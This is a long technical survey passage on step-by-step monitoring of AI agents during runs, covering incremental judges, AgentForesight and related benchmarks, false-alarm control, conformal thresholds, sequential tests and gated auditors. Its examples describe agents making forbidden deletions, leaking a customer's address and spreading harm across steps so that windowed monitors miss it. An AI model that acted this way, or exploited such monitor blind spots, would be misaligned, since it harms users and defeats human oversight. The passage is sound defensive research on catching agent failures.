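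The experiment's design partly explains the gap in accuracy, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge. They wrote the questions around the fields that the page displays, and a question about the whole session often cannot be answered from the end of the log. The program could have answered nearly all of the questions without a language model. The models were also looking up facts rather than judging the agent's conduct, so the experiment supports the claim about cost much better than any claim about detecting misbehaviour.

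The pages averaged about 4,750 tokens, which is a lot for a short run. If a judge read a page of that size with each of the clean-up agent's 40 steps, it would need 230,000 tokens, which would cost about twice as much as full rereading with caching. A compact record like this makes more sense for runs of several hundred steps, or for logs too long for any model to read whole.

A related experiment better illustrates what a summary can lose. An agent had to open 120 files in sequence and add up a number from each. It succeeded in 8 of 30 runs with its full history and in all 30 with the compact record, which kept a running total. Pakhomov and Nijkamp then had the agent alternate between adding and subtracting the numbers, which made the running total useless. In runs of 60 files, the agent succeeded 3 times out of 10 with the compact record and 6 out of 10 with its full history, though a gap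 that size could be due to chance.

When a model writes the summaries, limiting their length keeps s small but can push out the one fact that matters. With a limit of about 400 words, the agent failed in all three runs at 30 files and again at 60. Without the limit, it succeeded in three of five runs at 30 files and four of five at 60, but in only 3 of 10 at 120, where each run cost about $2.84.

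These agents were summarising for their own use, but a streaming judge also has to choose what to keep. For the clean-up agent, a record of every deleted path and every directory that was once write-protected would take very little space and be enough to catch the forbidden deletion at step 12. That record wouldn't reveal that the agent read a customer's address at step 3 and posted it on a public page at step 35, unless someone had thought to track the address too.

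## Judging a run while it is under way

An incremental judge can read the full prefix, a window or a summary, but its task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues define it as a function that the judge applies at every step k:

f(t₀, …, tₖ) = "continue" or "alarm"

In their version, an alarm also includes which agent was at fault and the step where the error occurred, which can be step k or an earlier one. For the clean-up agent, an ideal judge outputs "continue" eleven times and then raises an alarm that identifies step 12 as the error.

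### One run, forty verdicts

By step 40 of the clean-up run, an incremental judge has seen the same record as a post-hoc judge, but it has already given 39 verdicts, each without seeing the steps that followed.

Developers can't simply run a failure attribution method on each prefix of a run, because these methods assume the run failed. They always return a cause of failure, even at step 3 of a run in which nothing has gone wrong. An incremental judge must be able to output "continue", and on most runs it should do so every time.

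*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the missing steps matter, because it scores detectors of failed runs on both growing prefixes and finished traces of the same runs. It uses ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. On 376 coding runs, the best score was 0.818 averaged over four prefix lengths and 0.850 on finished traces. On 660 customer-service runs, the best scores were 0.645 and 0.665.

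Seeing the whole run helped little in either case. The four lengths appear to include the finished trace, which makes the early verdicts look somewhat better than they are. But on the customer-service runs, even the complete record barely distinguished failures from successes, so judging earlier could not reduce accuracy much.

### Recognising an error and forecasting a failure

An incremental judge can be built to answer either of two questions:

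- Recognition: is there an error among t₀, …, tₖ?
- Forecasting: what is P(the run will fail | t₀, …, tₖ)?

The evidence for recognition is, in principle, all in the prefix, but a forecast also depends on steps the agent hasn't taken yet. At step 11 of the clean-up run, the agent has done nothing wrong, so a recogniser should flag nothing. A forecaster might still reasonably give a high risk of failure if agents often fail at this kind of task.

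An agent can also break a rule and still succeed. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of a retail support agent against five rules for using its tools. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke a rule, so a perfect forecaster of failure would not have flagged them.

Some forecasts of failure come so early that they are unlikely to be based on a mistake by the agent. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict failure from the first round of interaction. The probes may be detecting how hard the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes testing this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

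A detector can also get much of its signal from the size of a run. When Zhao and colleagues added information about how steps depend on one another, ROC-AUC on the finished coding runs rose by 0.147 with a simple correction for run size, but the gain disappeared with a more flexible one. A long run may well be failing, but an operator can't tell from its length alone what the agent did wrong.

General-purpose models seem to forecast failure poorly without training for the task. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro whether runs would end in failure within three more steps. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.08 and 0.45 on four benchmarks. That was no better than a simple statistical method and far below the small monitor the researchers trained. This is an odd question for a judge because the answer depends on when the run will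 end as well as on whether it is going badly.

### How AgentForesight's data was made

Zhang and colleagues chose recognition in AgentForesight, published in May 2026. Their dataset has 2,272 runs, of which 1,158 are "safe", meaning they succeeded at the task, and 1,114 are "unsafe", meaning they failed. The runs come from small teams of agents, such as one that writes code and one that tests it, all using GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks cover mathematics, coding, and a category they call "agentic", which is web research or question answering. Runs average 11.5 turns.

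A run counted as safe only if its answer matched the reference, it contained no failed tool calls, and GPT-5.4 judged that every turn served the agent's stated sub-goal.

The failures came from the two sources described earlier. All 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 mathematics failures resulted from faults inserted into safe runs at randomly chosen steps. Most of the agentic failures (322 of 470) happened naturally. For these, five calls to GPT-5.4 proposed the decisive error, three more checked each proposal, and at least two of the three had to accept it on every criterion.

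*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses the same data to train a monitor that predicts whether a run will fail. The correct answers change with the task. If a run's error comes at step 12, the correct answer at step 11 is "continue" in AgentForesight and "this run will fail" in *Dream2Discern*.

No monitor could work out the second answer for a run with an inserted error. The researchers made that run from a successful one, and the first eleven steps of the two are identical, so the same text leads to both success and failure. *Dream2Discern* reports over 90% weighted accuracy on whole runs, but a monitor can reach that by waiting until the error appears.

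### Two stages of training

Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. In the first stage, each failed run supplied two prompts that differ by a single turn. One ends just before the decisive error, and the right verdict is "continue". The other includes the error, and the right verdict is an alarm with the correct step and agent. For each prompt x, training makes the right verdict v* more likely relative to a wrong verdict v that the untrained model had produced:

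m = log[π(v*|x) / π₀(v*|x)] − log[π(v|x) / π₀(v|x)]

loss = average of −log σ(0.1 × m)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the untrained model and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as m grows. Because the two prompts are almost the same, the model can lower the loss on both only by reacting to the turn that contains the error.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model produces eight answers to each prompt, and training favours the answers with above-average rewards:

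- A badly formatted answer receives a penalty.
- A correct "continue" receives +1.
- A missed error or a false alarm receives −1.
- A correct alarm receives a weighted average of a score for the step and a score for the agent.

The step score is exp(−(k̂ − k*)² / 2s²), where k̂ is the step the model picks, k* is the labelled step and s sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Picking the exact step scores 1, and a neighbouring step scores a little less.

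The untrained model had an exact-step F1 of 21.1 out of 100. The first training stage alone raised it to 35.6, the second alone to 50.4, and both together to 66.4. Zhang and colleagues write that training in a single stage makes the model answer "safe" to every prefix. That doesn't fit the second stage's score of 50.4, which is higher than the score of any general-purpose model they tested. Perhaps they are describing an earlier attempt.

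### Mostly a gain in restraint

The test set has 169 safe runs and 163 failures. Zhang and colleagues gave the general-purpose models the same instructions as their auditor, without any training on the data:

| | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-step F1 | 66.4 | 46.6 | 27.4 |
| False alarm rate | 2.4% | 43.2% | 85.8% |
| Failed runs where it named the exact step | 59.5% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
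| Failed runs where it raised any alarm | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Absolute step shift | 0.59 | 1.77 | 2.67 |

The fourth row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the published scores. They fit this formula exactly:

F1 = 2 × (exact hits) / (failed runs + all alarms)

For AgentForesight this gives 2 × 97 / (163 + 129) = 66.4%. Of the 129 alarms, 4 were on safe runs and 125 were on failed runs, so the auditor raised no alarm on the other 38 failed runs. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 142 alarms on failed runs and 73 on safe ones.

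The formula printed in the paper leaves out alarms on safe runs. Under that formula, the scores would be about 67 and 58, so roughly half of the 20-point lead comes from counting false alarms. Counting them is the better choice, because a judge that stops 43% of good runs is hardly usable. Training clearly taught the small model to raise fewer false alarms, but its advantage in finding errors is less certain. AgentForesight named the exact step in 97 failed runs and DeepSeek in 88, a gap that could easily be chance, and DeepSeek noticed more of the failures.

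Zhang and colleagues' analysis of mistakes covers the 4 false alarms and the 28 alarms that named the wrong step, 21 of which were off by one step, but it leaves out the largest group, the 38 failed runs with no alarm.

Like the absolute step shift, exact-step F1 doesn't measure when the alarm comes. In the coding runs, few turns are often left to save by then, because the runs average ten turns and most of the errors are in the second half.

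### How far the labels can be trusted

AgentForesight's lead is largest where the researchers inserted the errors. It beat DeepSeek by 27 points in mathematics and 30 in coding, but by only 7 on the agentic tasks, where most failures occurred naturally. Agentic errors may be harder to locate. The auditor may also have learned what inserted errors look like, because its training and test runs draw on the same short lists of faults (three for coding and four for mathematics).

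In one of the published examples, the inserted text would be easy for any careful reader to spot because it contradicts the line directly above it. The tests pass at step 8, but in the text inserted at step 9, the testing agent claims that the code has an off-by-one error.

Zhao and colleagues found this kind of problem in their own data. They required each inserted fault to be undetectable by trivial methods and confirmed as real by humans. One of their two sets of faults failed the first requirement because a rule that used no knowledge of agents found every altered step from a mark left by the editing. Neither set has passed the human check, so they draw no conclusions from either. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparable test.

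GPT-5.4 both proposed and checked the labels for the natural failures, so a consistent misreading would pass every vote. If the labels are biased towards steps that a language model tends to flag as suspicious, an auditor trained on them will look more accurate than it is.

The comparison with post-hoc judging is the least convincing part of the paper. AgentDebug, the post-hoc method mentioned earlier, read each complete run and scored only 9.6, the lowest overall result among methods built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. It was designed for runs already known to have failed, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a "safe" option for this test. They attribute its low score to that mismatch and say it often flags an early step of a safe run. In mathematics, though, it flagged none of the failed runs, which is the opposite of what a method that assumes failure should do.

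The result doesn't show that judging online beats judging with hindsight, because AgentForesight was trained on nearly 2,000 runs from the same dataset, while AgentDebug used a model with no such training. A fair comparison would train the same model on complete runs with the same labels, or at least let DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the complete runs too.

### The test on other systems' failures

To find out whether the auditor works on unfamiliar systems, Zhang and colleagues tested it on Who&When, the collection of 184 failures described earlier. They report that AgentForesight identified the exact step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. They don't state how many runs these percentages are based on.

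The figures don't fit a single total. In full, AgentForesight's results are 57.69% for the step and 73.08% for the agent, which match 15 and 19 out of 26. GPT-4.1's match 16 and 28 out of 42. No whole number out of 184 gives 57.69%. The simplest explanation is that each model's accuracy covers only the runs on which it raised an alarm. The largest denominator that fits any model is 43, so at least 43 runs were probably in the test:

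| | Exact step, out of runs with an alarm | Exact step, out of 43 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 15 of 26 = 57.7% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 of 42 = 38.1% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16 of 43 = 37.2% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15 of 41 = 36.6% | 35% |

On this reading, AgentForesight no longer leads. It found the exact step in as many runs as the untrained model it was built from, and it raised no alarm on about 17 of the 43 failures. Every run in Who&When failed, so AgentForesight's low false alarm rate does not improve its score on this test.

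For comparison, *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing responsibility in multi-agent systems, reports 30.4% for an ordinary prompted judge that went through all 184 runs step by step. The evidence that AgentForesight's training carries over to new systems is therefore weak. Its restraint may still carry over, but testing that would require successful runs from those systems.

### Judges without hindsight, reviewers with it

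*Counsel*, published in June 2026, avoids some of these problems by having people check the judge's work. The agents handled retail customers or analysed data. At each model call, a judge decided whether there was an error and wrote a short critique, without seeing later steps or its own earlier verdicts.

Three experienced data scientists then reviewed 1,131 of these flags. Unlike the judges, they could read the whole run, including the steps after the flag. They marked each flag as entirely right, right about the location but poorly reasoned, or unwarranted. On 15 runs that all three reviewed, they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78).

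The paper's headline is that the strongest judge agreed with the reviewers on about 88% of locations and 65% of explanations. The published counts, pooled over all agents and tasks, come out slightly lower:

| Judge | Flags | Right location | Right location and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |

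These figures are encouraging for judges that cannot see the rest of the run. More reasoning before the verdict made a large difference, though it uses more compute.

The percentages measure precision, the share of flags that were correct. The judges' recall is unknown because the reviewers didn't search for errors that every judge had missed. The judges read the same runs, though, so their counts of correct flags can still be compared. GPT-OSS with high effort produced 250 entirely correct flags, while Qwen3, with slightly higher precision, produced only 148.

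A correct flag in *Counsel* is also a weaker reason to act than an alarm in AgentForesight. The judge in *Counsel* had instructions to flag any error, including a step that was merely inefficient. Stopping the agent at every correct flag would therefore interrupt many runs that were going to succeed.

In another small experiment, a judge checked each step of a retail agent as it worked and could ask it to try once more. Most versions of the judge had no clear effect on the agent's success. The only significant improvement came when the judge's prompt included 20 critiques that the reviewers had approved.

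### An error that the agent repairs

In the earlier example, an agent mistypes a path at step 5 and fixes it at step 6. In another run, it never notices the mistake and fails. With hindsight, the right verdict at step 5 is "continue" for the first run and "alarm" for the second. But the two runs are identical through that step, so no judge can get both verdicts right at that point.

Zhang and colleagues mostly exclude runs in which the agents recover from a mistake. They filter out successful runs that contain a failed tool call or a turn that strays from its sub-goal, and they discard an inserted error if the agents recover from it. The 2.4% false alarm rate therefore comes from runs with unusually few mistakes.

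Even so, three of the four false alarms involved a slip that the agents corrected themselves. In one, a checking tool reported that 13 did not equal the expected answer, 11. The auditor had already raised the alarm by the time the agent redid the algebra and got 11. On ordinary runs, where such slips are common, its false alarm rate would probably be well above 2.4%.

Whether to raise the alarm at once depends on the stakes. Let q be the chance that the agent repairs the error unaided, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the cost of interrupting it needlessly. If an alarm always prevents the loss, raising it is better than staying silent when

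(1 − q) × L > q × c

If agents repair nine out of ten mistyped paths, raising an alarm is worthwhile only if an unrepaired path does more than nine times as much harm as an interruption. It usually doesn't. The judge should raise the alarm immediately for the deletion at step 12, because the agent's chance of repairing it is close to zero and the harm is large.

When the damage can still be repaired, waiting a few steps can provide the missing evidence. Huang and colleagues compare two runs in which an agent helps a customer whose phone can't send picture messages. Both start with the same diagnosis. The successful agent then checks the network settings and switches the phone from 2G to a faster network. The other calls a tool that doesn't exist and repeats earlier repairs without changing the network. Their monitor raised its first alarm at step 13 of 20, when the agent's behaviour had already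 begun to differ between the runs.

Many runs labelled as failures may also have been recoverable partway through. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang and colleagues changed an action or a tool's response in recorded runs and let the agents continue from there. Of the verified continuations of failed runs, 85.7% succeeded. Some of the changes may themselves have removed the error, so this isn't a rate of unaided recovery, but it suggests that most of those runs could still have succeeded at the point of the change.

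### Harm spread over many steps

In other runs, no step looks wrong by itself. Suppose the clean-up agent needs disk space. At step 8 it deletes last year's backups, which seems fine because the invoices in them are also in an archive. At step 20 it moves the archive to the trash, where anyone can still recover it. At step 33 it empties the trash, which deletes the last copy of the invoices.

A judge with a five-step window never sees two of these actions together. A judge with the full prefix has all the information it needs at step 33, without seeing any later steps, and can save the invoices if it can block the command. A streaming judge can do the same only if its summary still mentions both the backups and the archive.

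*SafetyDrift* (2026) defines the general problem as a run in which every action is safe in its immediate context, yet the run as a whole violates a safety property. Its example is an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. The paper argues that monitors which judge each step separately cannot detect the violation. This is true of a monitor given only the email. But if the context includes the document, sending the email is no longer a safe action, and an incremental judge can flag it at that step. According to *PASTABench* (2026), existing guard models typically assess each decision independently, so many of them would miss the violation.

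Judging a run while it is under way is much harder when no single action completes the harm. An agent might delete customer records it considers duplicates, one per step, and be wrong about a third of them. After thirty steps the database is badly damaged, but there is no obvious step at which a judge should have objected. The first few wrong deletions are ordinary mistakes, and the judge has to decide how many make a pattern.

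Researchers who label such runs have to decide which steps to mark. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a paper on steering agents away from harmful commands, marks only the steps that directly carry out an attack, though it acknowledges that the preparatory steps may be risky too. *StepSafe* (2026) has separate labels for the first action that reveals preparation for the harm, the action that crosses a boundary, and the action that does the damage. Under its instructions, an agent's later actions don't turn innocent information gathering into a violation.

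The first of those labels is difficult for a judge to assign during the run, because the annotators read the complete trajectory and know which preparations led to a bad outcome. In the invoice example they might choose step 8, but deleting old backups does no harm in most clean-up runs, so a judge that objected every time would usually be wrong. The step would be even harder to recognize if the agent were deliberately evading detection, and AgentForesight's data doesn't include such cases.

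*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a case in which a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, reacted at the wrong moment. Its score passed the alarm threshold while an agent was retrieving a private history, then dropped to 0.15 out of 1 when the agent sent the history out of the account. The same classifier gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a request that involved only writing a note.

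## Keeping false alarms down over many checks

A judge that checks every step can be right nearly every time and still flag many good runs. If each check of a good run has a chance a of raising a false alarm, and the checks err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is

1 − (1 − a)ᵀ

If each step is checked once and each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% in a 40-step run and 98% in a 400-step run. To keep that chance at 5%, the false alarm rate per check can be at most about 0.13% for 40 steps, or 0.013% for 400.

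Successive checks aren't independent, though, because the judge reads nearly the same text each time. If it misreads a harmless command at step 6, it will probably misread it again at step 7. In the extreme case where all the false alarms fall in the same runs, the judge flags only 1% of good runs, each 40 times. If no run gets more than one false alarm, the judge flags 40 × 1% = 40% of good runs, slightly more than with independent errors.

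*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured how false alarms add up over a run, using a probe that flags calls in which an agent leaks information. At a nominal rate of 5% per call, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag if flags were independent. The actual share was 59%, because flags clustered in the same episodes. That reduction was small, and it may differ with another monitor, so developers have to measure the false alarm rate on whole runs rather than calculate it from the rate per check.

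### When bad runs are rare

As with StepShield's judge, most alerts can be false when bad runs are rare, even if the false alarm rate per run is low. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses the standard formula. If π is the share of runs that are bad, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate per run, then

share of alerts that are true = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

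If one run in a thousand is bad, about 1.7% of the StepShield judge's alerts are true. For half of its alerts to be true, the judge could flag no more than about 0.1% of good runs. With 40 independent checks per run, each check could then raise a false alarm at most about once in 42,000 times.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of alerts were true, but 87% of the test runs had failed. One of its detectors catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs. At those rates, 25% of its alerts would be true if one run in 20 failed, and only 6% if one in 100 failed.

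The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the kind of harmless runs being checked. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculated this share for one detector when 2% of runs are attacks. It was 11.7% if all the other runs were ordinary harmless ones, and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easier to mistake for attacks.

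### A threshold from the highest scores of good runs

The most direct remedy is to set the alarm threshold on whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the judge gives every step a suspicion score. For a limit of 5%, split conformal calibration works like this:

1. Collect 99 good runs that played no part in building the judge.
2. Score every step of each run, and keep only the highest score from each.
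3. Sort these 99 scores and use the fifth from the top as the threshold.
4. In a new run, raise an alarm the first time a score exceeds the threshold.

With n good runs and a false-alarm rate limit of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the runs' highest scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

If the new run is good and comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% chance of happening.

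The method requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change any of the probabilities, but the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) relies on this too when it calibrates a failure detector for two-armed robots in the same way.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over good runs of all lengths, so a 400-step run may have a much higher chance of a false alarm than a 40-step one. It is also an average over the sets of calibration runs the developer might have drawn. With only 99 calibration runs, the true rate for a particular threshold could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

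A strict limit also takes a lot of data. The 0.1% limit in the example above requires at least 999 good runs. Calibrating on good runs doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, as *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) notes.

### Wald's sequential test

A threshold on the highest score ignores weaker evidence that builds up over several steps. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up such evidence and stops as soon as there is enough:

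1. Estimate how probable each observation is in a good run and in a bad run.
2. Start a running ratio at 1, and after each step multiply it by P(observation | bad) / P(observation | good).
3. Raise an alarm if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, declare the run good if it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continue.

Here α is the tolerated false alarm rate and β is the tolerated share of missed bad runs. The actual error rates are close to these limits.

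Suppose a judge calls each step "fine" or "suspicious". It finds 10% of steps suspicious in good runs and 40% in bad ones. A suspicious step then multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a fine step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limits are 18 and about 0.105. One run might go as follows:

| Step | Verdict | Multiply by | Running ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | 2/3 | 0.67 |
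| 2 | Suspicious | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Fine | 2/3 | 1.78 |
| 4 | Suspicious | 4 | 7.11 |
| 5 | Suspicious | 4 | 28.4 |

The test raises an alarm at step 5, although none of the three suspicious steps would have justified one alone.

If the observations are independent and the two sets of probabilities are right, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. But Wald's test treats a run as good or bad from the first step, which suits agents badly. If the clean-up agent's first eleven steps all look fine, the ratio falls to 0.09 at step 6, and the test stops with a verdict of good six steps before the deletion.

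### A bound that holds however long the run

A monitor can drop the lower limit and keep watching until the run ends. The running ratio is then an example of an e-process, a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value in a good run is at most 1, whatever rule determines when to stop. Ville's inequality gives the bound:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α in a good run) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20, and at most 5% of good runs ever reach it, no matter how many steps they take.

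A betting example shows why. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at each step that the run is bad, at odds that would be fair if it were good, stopping on reaching $20. If the run is good, the gambler's expected holding can't rise above $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The bets in the table are fair because the average factor in a good run is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.

The bet has to be fair at each step given everything that has happened so far, but the steps don't have to be independent. Suppose that in good runs, a suspicious step is followed by another one half the time. After a suspicious step, the average factor is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 2.3, and the bound no longer holds unless the monitor adjusts its odds.

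A long run of steps that look fine also slows detection. After eleven such steps the ratio is about 0.012, and even if every later step looks suspicious, it doesn't reach 20 until step 17. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a method for detecting when a model's predictions become unreliable. The method reduces this delay by splitting the stake among bets that start at different times. If the monitor divides the dollar equally among 40 bets, one starting at each step, the total reaches 20 at step 15, and Ville's bound still applies.

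Step 15 is still three steps after the deletion. With only two possible verdicts, a single suspicious step can at most quadruple the evidence, so this monitor can't raise an alarm over one disastrous action. To do that, it would need a finer score, with some values so rare in good runs that a single one is enough. For harm that takes a single step, the threshold on the highest score is probably the more natural choice.

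### Sequential tests on agents

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn the scores from any judge into a sequential test. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of the scores in good and bad runs, so they train a small classifier for each step. It estimates the chance of failure from the scores so far, and the ratio follows:

M = [P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)] × [P(success) / P(failure)]

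When the ratio is estimated, the bets may not be fair, and an alarm threshold of 1/α can produce too many false alarms. In the paper's tests, a variant of Ville's rule exceeded its false alarm limit on four of six datasets.

Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the highest M in each of a set of held-out successful runs, which combines the e-process with the conformal method. They also add a margin in case those runs happen to be unrepresentative. With their settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful runs, and a 0.1% limit requires more than 10,000. With fewer runs, the monitor never raises an alarm.

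One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that an agent answered by searching. The limit was 40% of successful runs:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Variant of Ville's rule | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Judge's score, calibrated on whole runs | 12% | 36% |

Among the methods that kept to the limit, E-valuator caught the most failures, but few operators could accept a limit of 40%. The last method also flagged far fewer successful runs, so the gap in recall doesn't measure how much better the ratio is than the plain score.

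The token savings were also modest. On the MATH problem set, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved as many tokens and kept 84% of the correct answers. On its best dataset, E-valuator used 80% of the tokens and kept 90% of the accuracy.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) question whether E-valuator's added complexity is worthwhile. They compared it with a single fixed threshold on the judge's score, using mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. Both methods kept false alarms within the limit, except that the version of E-valuator based on Ville's rule exceeded it for one model at the strictest settings.

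On the mathematics problems, E-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions, but the single threshold raised alarms much earlier, about halfway through. Sadhuka and colleagues had instead found that E-valuator stops failed runs sooner. The two papers appear to measure different things. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failures each method catches, so a method that also catches the difficult, late ones looks slower.

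Neither paper tests runs of hundreds of steps. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a coding agent allowed up to 500 steps on SWE-bench Lite tasks. Its monitor learns simple rules, such as combinations of repeated actions and tool errors. At each step it bets according to whether any rule applies, and it stops the agent when the evidence reaches 100. Each step where a rule applies raises the evidence by only about 6.5%, so the monitor can't stop the agent before about step 73.

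The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failed runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, saving 34% of tokens. This is a much better tradeoff than skipping tasks at random. The false alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%, so the result is little evidence of whether the guarantee holds.

### When the agent or the tasks change

All of these methods rely on new good runs resembling the old ones. Suppose a developer updates the agent, and the judge now finds 25% of the steps in good runs suspicious, up from 10%. In the betting example, the evidence then tends to grow during good runs, and a long enough one will almost certainly set off the alarm. A conformal threshold also gives too many false alarms if the update raises the highest scores of good runs.

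Not every change does this. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that the scores of successful robot runs looked much the same on new tasks as on familiar ones. But a developer can't know in advance whether the scores will hold steady after a given change, and has to check with new labelled runs.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, examine a related problem, in which a developer measures a judge's error rates once and uses them to correct its verdicts on other agents. Suppose the judge passes 90% of successful runs and fails 80% of failed ones. A new agent succeeds 60% of the time but takes longer routes, and the judge passes only 70% of its successes. The judge then passes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50% of its runs, and the usual correction gives

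(0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) ≈ 43%

This is worse than the uncorrected figure. The danger seems real. In an earlier analysis, which the paper cites but did not rerun, three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third.

The paper's remedy is to have people label a random sample of each agent's runs. In one simulation, labelling 12% of the runs kept the average error in the estimated success rate at about 0.02.

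Ameur and colleagues also use an e-process, but over a stream of finished runs rather than the steps of one run. They bet against each possible success rate as human labels come in. The rates for which the evidence against them stays below 1/α form an interval. A developer can check this interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough.

In 200 simulated streams of 3,000 runs each, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of streams. The e-process intervals did so in 99.5% of streams, but they were wider. The main results are semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the method with live judges on real agents.

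This method prevents false conclusions about how often an agent succeeds, but it can't stop a bad run in progress because it counts a run only after the run has finished. It also assumes a stable success rate, which requires one unchanged agent and independently drawn tasks.

Finished runs can also show when a monitor needs recalibrating. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes an e-process that tests whether an error rate stays below a set limit while conditions change. For a judge that watches agents at work, the test would use whether the judge flagged each good run. Evidence of a violation would tend to build up once the false alarm rate exceeded the limit. People would also have to label some of the runs the judge didn't flag, since the flagged runs alone don't show how many good runs there were.

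## Checking fewer steps, or using a smaller monitor

A judge that reads fewer steps costs less and has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The clean-up agent only lists directories or reads files in most of its 40 steps, so there is little for a judge to catch in them. A developer could have the judge read only the risky steps, or replace it with a monitor so small that checking every step costs almost nothing.

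### A gate in front of the judge

A gate is a cheap first check that decides which steps the judge will read. If it selects a share p of the steps, then

average cost per step = cost of the gate + p × cost of the judge

For the clean-up agent, a gate might select every deletion and every change of permissions. If that came to 4 of the 40 steps, the judge would do a tenth of the work. It would still read step 9, where the agent removes the write protection, and step 12, where it deletes the directory. But the judge would miss any problem in a step the gate skips.

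In StepShield's cascade, the first check could also raise alarms by itself, which caused many false alarms. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a framework from Purdue University whose gate can only refer actions to the judge. The gate's single-event rules check the action the agent is about to take, for example for certain text in a shell command. Its sequence rules also check earlier records, so they can select an outgoing transfer because the agent read sensitive data a few steps before.

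The agent waits while the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the selected action, the task description and the most recent records, and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the framework then blocks the action and terminates the agent.

A language model also writes the rules. Tuning starts from a generic prompt for the judge and a single rule, which selects every action that could change something or send information out. In each round, the rule-writing model receives examples of harmful runs that the system missed and harmless ones that it flagged, and proposes new rules and a new prompt. The framework keeps them only if they increase

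J = recall − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens per run / tokens per run at the start)

On this scale, saving all the tokens counts as much as 10 percentage points of recall. One point of false alarms cancels out one point of recall, which probably penalizes false alarms too little for deployed agents, since most of their runs are harmless.

### What the gate saved and what it missed

The test used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues at Purdue kept only runs on which the benchmark's rule-based checker and its LLM judge agreed, so many of the ambiguous cases are missing. They tuned the system on 80 runs and tested it on 149 others, 81 of them harmful:

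| | Judge reads every action | Gate and prompt before tuning | Gate and prompt after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| False alarm rate | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Judge calls per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
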